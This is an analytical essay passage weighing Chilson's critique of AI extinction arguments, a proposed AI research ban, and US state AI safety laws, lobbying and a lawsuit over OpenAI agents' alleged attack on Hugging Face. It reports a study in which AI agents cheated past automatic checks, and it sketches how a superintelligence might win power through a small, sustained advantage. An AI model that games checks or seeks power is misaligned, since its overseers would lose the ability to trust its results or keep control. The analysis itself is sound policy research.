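### Markets, crops and pigeons

Chilson also draws on emergent order, the theory behind his preference for light regulation. He argues that markets meet the book's definition of intelligence because prices predict scarcity and steer resources to where people value them most. Nobody fully understands or controls markets, yet they have produced "unprecedented prosperity, not existential catastrophe". Similarly, farmers grew food for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry. He concludes that people can live well with powerful things they have grown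 but don't understand.

The authors would accept part of this. Their supplement uses the stock market as an example of something that predicts better than any individual in a narrow field, so they don't regard every powerful predictor as a threat. But a market consists of people. It steers toward what buyers will pay for, and it serves human ends largely because all the buyers need food and shelter. Species that can't buy anything have fared worse. In the nineteenth century, commercial hunters supplying American cities drove the passenger pigeon, once among the most numerous birds on the continent, to the edge of extinction, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. The comparison with markets is reassuring only if people would remain in the buyers' position. As for crops, farmers could learn from a bad harvest and plant again.

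Chilson has a better argument about constraint. He argues that to learn about the world and act in it, a superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems, which would react to what it did. With so many other parties involved, it couldn't work out a winning plan in isolation. This is persuasive as long as an AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and so has to bargain with them. The constraint would weaken if companies and governments handed that work to machines, as Hendrycks expects competition to make them do.

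Vaid ran a small test of whether a crowd of AI agents can correct itself without anyone in charge. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. When 64 planted honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent at the end. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Chilson could fairly cite this as an example of decentralised correction.

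The same study shows when such correction fails. In smaller teams, a warning held cheating to 20 percent when the record left out whether the cheat had passed the automatic check. When the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the same warning. The false approval misled these teams roughly as a false price misleads a market. Emergent order works well when the signals that people or machines respond to are accurate, but reinforcement learning depends on automatic checks that are sometimes wrong.

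### What nobody can predict

Chilson's last argument against the diagnosis is that some things are beyond the reach of any intelligence. He relies on computational irreducibility, which the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram named in the 1980s. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through the steps. A clock, by contrast, allows a shortcut. To find where its hour hand will be in a million hours, you can divide a million by twelve and move the hand forward by the remainder, which is four.

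Wolfram's favourite candidate is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts with a row of white squares with one black square in the middle. Each square in the next row depends on the square above it and that square's two neighbours. It is black if the left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two is, but not if both conditions hold. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, and the white squares at the edges are left out, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The rule is short, but the middle column looks random, and Wolfram conjectured that nobody can find the column's millionth square much faster than by working through the rows.

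Chilson argues that economies, societies and ecosystems behave this way too. A superintelligence that tried to steer civilization would face the same uncertainty as human planners, "just with more computational resources to waste on unsolvable problems". This is Hayek's case against central planning, applied to a machine. Chilson asserts without demonstrating that these systems are irreducible, but it would be surprising if anyone could forecast a whole economy in detail.

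Chaos sets a related limit, because tiny measurement errors grow until they swamp a forecast. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper. On those figures, greater ability would help very little. A superintelligence whose instruments were a million times more precise could predict fewer than nine more bounces, because nine bounces multiply an error almost two million times.

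But a limit on what an AI can predict doesn't necessarily limit its power. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from the research group AI Impacts, accepts that chaos brings diminishing returns to intelligence, but points out that the statistics of a chaotic system can still be predictable. A casino, for example, makes money without being able to predict any single spin of the roulette wheel. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum post, objects that arguments of this kind prove too much, because the same logic would apply to humans. People can't predict the weather a month ahead, yet they dominate every other large animal.

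To gain power, an AI would need an advantage over its rivals, but a small one could be enough if the contest were long. Suppose two players have 100 chips each and bet one chip a round until one of them has them all. A player with a 51 percent chance of winning each round will take everything about 98 percent of the time, even without being able to predict any round. If the same player starts with 10 chips against 190, the chance falls to about 33 percent. Humanity would start with nearly all the chips, and it could also change the rules or stop playing. The unpredictability of the world is therefore a reason to doubt the book's certainty that people would lose, but it doesn't make them safe.

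### The ban

Chilson calls the proposed ban "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". Governments would outlaw research into a general-purpose technology that already improves health and productivity, and international bodies with military force would police the ban. He thinks this would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. He particularly objects to the book's claim that its measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives".

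*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, another page of the supplement, admits that "something would be lost" but argues that the loss would be small, because nine of the chips would cost at least $270,000. It also argues that a limit set too low would only hamper a few people's projects, while one set too high would kill everyone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* adds that advanced AI chips are specialised, that very few companies can make them, and that the largest data centres are visible from space, so inspectors could watch the industry with little effect on ordinary computers. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* discusses the use of force by analogy with nuclear weapons. It calls military action a last resort and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

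This is a reasonable defence of controls on chips. A government that inspects warehouses full of $30,000 processors isn't spying on its citizens, and few people regard the inspection of uranium plants as tyranny. The ban on research is much harder to defend that way, because it would criminalise running certain experiments or publishing certain ideas. The authors say the ban is needed because better algorithms would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. They also warn that plans that start later would have "higher costs to personal freedoms". If knowledge leaked despite the ban, governments would have to lower the limit on chips and watch more people, so the authors' own reasoning partly supports Chilson's fear of a permanent emergency.

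Scher and colleagues, who turned the idea into a draft agreement, acknowledge that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they consider this risk smaller than the one the world already faces from AI that helps governments with surveillance and repression. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many. An executive council led by the United States and China would govern the system, so an authoritarian state would help decide what researchers everywhere may study.

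The case for accepting all this looks strongest if extinction is nearly certain, but many people who fear AI don't think it is. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say. The reviewer thinks that many of the usual reasons for dismissing the danger fail on close inspection and that the book answers them fairly well, but that it "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states".

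Chilson's objections weaken that claim of certainty the most. They do less to weaken Scher and colleagues' argument that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since societies impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. To answer that argument, a critic would have to show that the chance is far below 10 percent, that the ban wouldn't reduce it much, or that the ban would carry a comparable risk of permanent tyranny. Chilson's charge of authoritarianism could become an argument for the last point, but he doesn't estimate how likely that tyranny would be.

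## 2024 to 2026: the safety lobby and the cost of catastrophic-risk laws

No government has adopted anything like the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The bills on catastrophic risk that American states debated between 2024 and 2026 were much milder, mainly requiring the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious accidents. Chilson objects to state AI laws because he thinks broad rules written in advance cost too much and end up protecting large companies from small ones. These objections don't depend on whether superintelligence would kill anyone. The technopanic paper also claims that a few rich donors built the movement that now asks for such rules.

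### Donors

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into training people to fight "rogue AI". They also name it as the main funder in 2022 of the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction. They report that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given $665.8 million to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They quote Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist, who thinks interest in the subject grew because funders cultivated it "very strategically".

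The first figure comes from a July 2023 *Washington Post* article. Stephen McAleese, who added up Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for an online forum that same month, got about $336 million, so the *Post* either overestimated or counted grants that he left out. The money paid for scholarships, prizes, think tanks and YouTube channels as well as research. Buterin made his gift in 2021, two years before the pause letter. He gave Shiba Inu, a meme cryptocurrency, and the gift's dollar value depended heavily on the day it was priced. It makes little sense to add the two figures, because one totals grants paid over several years and the other is a single windfall that the recipient can spend whenever it likes.

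Even the lower figure is a lot of money for a small field, and it paid for some political capacity. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that started the main fight over state law in 2024. But proving influence would require showing that legislators backed rules they would otherwise have opposed, which the technopanic paper doesn't attempt. Public opinion also gave legislators a reason to act. Before either letter appeared, most Americans in the Monmouth poll wanted a federal AI agency.

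The safety lobby's record is mixed too. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Politico reported that he did so partly because OpenAI's lobbyists urged him to.

### Money in elections

The AI industry began spending heavily on politics later, and its money went directly into elections. In the summer of 2025, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future set out to defeat candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Politico reports that by June 2026 the network had raised more than $75 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Super PACs backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

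Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 elections. The total includes gifts from Anthropic, which has ties to Public First, a rival network that supports regulation, so it overstates what opponents of regulation had to spend. Still, all of this money was for politics in a single election season, while much of Open Philanthropy's went to research and education.

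The most expensive contest shows that the spending totals are a poor measure of influence. Alex Bores, a New York State legislator who had written an AI safety law, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Groups that favour tough rules spent more than $18 million on his behalf, about $12 million of it from Public First Action. Despite this advantage, he narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law.

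After that, the industry's super PACs became more cautious. Sledge (2026) reports in the Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. His figures, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), show that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs had backed lost in November.

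Election results depend on many things besides AI, so these defeats don't prove that the money was wasted. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reports that both camps now spend heavily in both state and federal races.

### What the laws require

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and build a way to shut it down. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. A statement from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark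 AI Bill*, lists the uses he had in mind: attacks on critical infrastructure, automated crime, and chemical, nuclear or biological weapons. All of these involve people misusing AI, so a legislator could support the bill without believing that AI might turn on humanity.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, whose main duties apply to developers that pass the same computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish an account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or prohibit any release.

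New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition that this provision be removed. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Politico that OpenAI had pressed her to copy California's approach. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, even though it requires outside audits.

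| Bill | Outcome | Published safety plan | Outside audit | Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Yes | Yes | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Enacted, 2025 | Yes | No | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, 2025 | Yes | No | 72 hours |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Enacted, 2026 | Yes | Yes | 72 hours |

### Who pays

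In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that overregulation was the biggest threat to competition in AI. He testified in his own name and mentioned none of the bills in the table, so they test only his general argument.

He argues that compliance takes a larger share of a small company's income than of a big one's, because lawyers and paperwork cost both nearly the same. He also draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often use their political influence to shape regulation to keep rivals out.

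Research on privacy law provides good evidence for the point about compliance costs. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018. The market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google gained market share. But the European law applied to nearly every business that handled personal data. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, so they burden established companies but not most of their challengers.

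SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too recently for good measurements of its cost. A high guess is that a company would hire 50 people to comply, at $500,000 each per year, for a total of $25 million a year. That is 5 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.25 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue. The real figure is probably lower, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

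SB 1047 could have burdened AI companies much more. Its phrase "unreasonable risk" is open to argument, so a cautious company might have delayed a useful model for months to be sure of its position in court. Chilson's worry about lost innovation applies best to a vague rule like this.

The way companies behaved partly supports Stigler's theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is odd if it would have protected them from competition. But by 2026 OpenAI was promoting state laws. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told Politico that he wanted large states to "mirror each other" until their laws amounted to a national standard. Safety advocates generally want stricter laws than he does. So an established firm did shape the rules, as Stigler would expect, but mostly to lighten its own obligations.

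### Open models

An open model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. Chilson argues that such models let a small company build a product without paying to train its own system, and that rules discouraging their release therefore reduce competition. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also say that extreme precautions could derail open-source AI.

This was a fair objection to SB 1047. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall them or stop a stranger from removing the safeguards. Wiener amended the bill to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and to shift responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining the model. A developer would still have had to consider what strangers might do with smaller changes, and its lawyers might well have advised against an open release.

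The objection is much weaker against SB 53, because a company can publish a safety plan and still release its model openly. The computing threshold also leaves out many open models. DeepSeek-R1, among the strongest of them in early 2025, took about one twenty-fifth of the threshold number of operations to train. As developers use more computing power, more open models will exceed the threshold, unless California raises it.

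### Fifty sets of rules

Chilson mainly asked Congress to preempt "restrictive" state AI laws. At a hearing on 1 April 2025, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), he said that states had introduced more than 900 AI bills since January and that this patchwork threatened American leadership. But he praised an earlier Utah act that extends ordinary consumer protection to AI and lets companies try out products under supervision. The first company to sign up was developing a mental-wellness app for teenagers. He again asked for rules on how AI is used, the approach governments already take to the software in medical devices and cars.

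The nine hundred are proposals on every AI topic, from deepfakes to hiring, and states enact only a small share of the bills introduced. The few laws on catastrophic risk are similar. A developer that reports every serious incident within a day will meet the deadlines in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires audits, which add cost but don't conflict with the other two states' requirements. Conflicting rules are a more serious problem in areas such as hiring and privacy, where many more companies have to comply.

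Congress has been reluctant to preempt the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

The White House could also stop a state law just by objecting to it, as it did with Utah's HB 286. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed the bill, which would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection, report serious incidents and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Encode supported it. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's leadership that it categorically opposed the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill failed. A Republican legislature gave up a bill much like California's law even though no federal standard existed to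 replace it. Chilson had asked for more than that, because he wanted Congress to combine preemption with "safe harbor" laws, which protect companies that follow a few clearly defined practices.

He has also opposed federal rules made by the president alone. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, criticised President Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that helps the government obtain supplies for national defence. Chilson argued that the act is for emergencies and that "there is no emergency here". His objection is to the president's use of this power, so Congress could still impose the same duties. He also complained that the order's definition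 of AI was broad enough to cover financial software from the 1980s, a problem the state laws avoid by setting a computing threshold.

### Approval before release

In May 2026 the Trump administration itself considered an order that would have required government testing and approval of new models, after officials were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*, Chilson objects that approval "would create a false sense of security", because laboratory tests can reveal only a limited amount about a technology that people will use in so many settings.

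Newsom had used the same phrase for a different reason in his veto letter, which GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes. He thought a law limited to the largest models would distract the public from smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required developers to get government approval, so Chilson's objection applies to the White House idea but not to either bill.

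An imperfect test can still be worth having. If testing removes a fifth of the risk but people become careless because they trust it, their carelessness would have to increase the remaining risk by more than a quarter before the test did more harm than good. That could happen, but anyone claiming it does would need to provide evidence.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave Politico a stronger argument against compulsory approval. She said many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and a barrier to release would lengthen the period in which only the company can examine them. She would prefer to give officials early access to new models but no power to block their release. Chilson backed something similar when Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed to voluntary government testing, since officials may know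 things about foreign adversaries that companies don't. This puts him close to some of his usual opponents, though they still disagree over whether testing should be compulsory.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $10 billion and guards against a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.01 percentage points, because its cost is one ten-thousandth of the disaster's. If the chance starts at 1 percent, the rule has to remove only a hundredth of it. If the chance starts at one in a million, even eliminating it would save only $100 million on average, a hundredth of what the rule costs.

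The answer also depends on how much the rule slows AI down. Chilson told the House Oversight Committee that analysts expect AI to have a global economic impact of $19.9 trillion through 2030. A rule that reduced this by 1 percent would cost $199 billion, and to be worthwhile it would have to cut the chance of disaster by about 0.2 percentage points. If five companies each spent $25 million on compliance and the rule caused no delay, a cut of one in 800,000 would be enough.

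A sceptic can object that nobody can measure such small changes in probability, and that almost any rule looks worthwhile if the potential loss is large enough. A rule might even increase the danger, for example by driving research to countries that take fewer precautions.

Defenders of precaution reply that doing nothing also relies on a guess that the risk is negligible, and that nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep the other choice open. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but delay can also be irreversible, since a patient may die waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered.

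The reply supports a cheap rule that produces information much better than it supports one that stops research. Reports of serious incidents would help supply the evidence of risk that Chilson and Smith say regulators should have before acting.

### California v. OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, in a prominent test of after-the-fact enforcement (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may now have to decide whether OpenAI was cautious enough, two years after Chilson told Federal News Network that AI companies had been "quite cautious" about the misuse of their technology.

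The case has the advantages that supporters of this system claim. No official had to foresee the attack, the court can examine what OpenAI did, and a costly defeat would be a warning to every other developer. But the process is slow. California sued four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years, during which OpenAI will probably release several new generations of models. The state can sue only because the damage was limited enough to leave a court to hear the case and a company able to pay.

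Lawsuits and disclosure laws can also support each other. Chilson, the former FTC official, explained in his 2024 testimony that the agency may be able to sue a company for deception if it claims to follow a standard and doesn't. SB 53 requires the largest developers to put their safety promises in writing, and lawyers can cite those promises if they sue after an accident.
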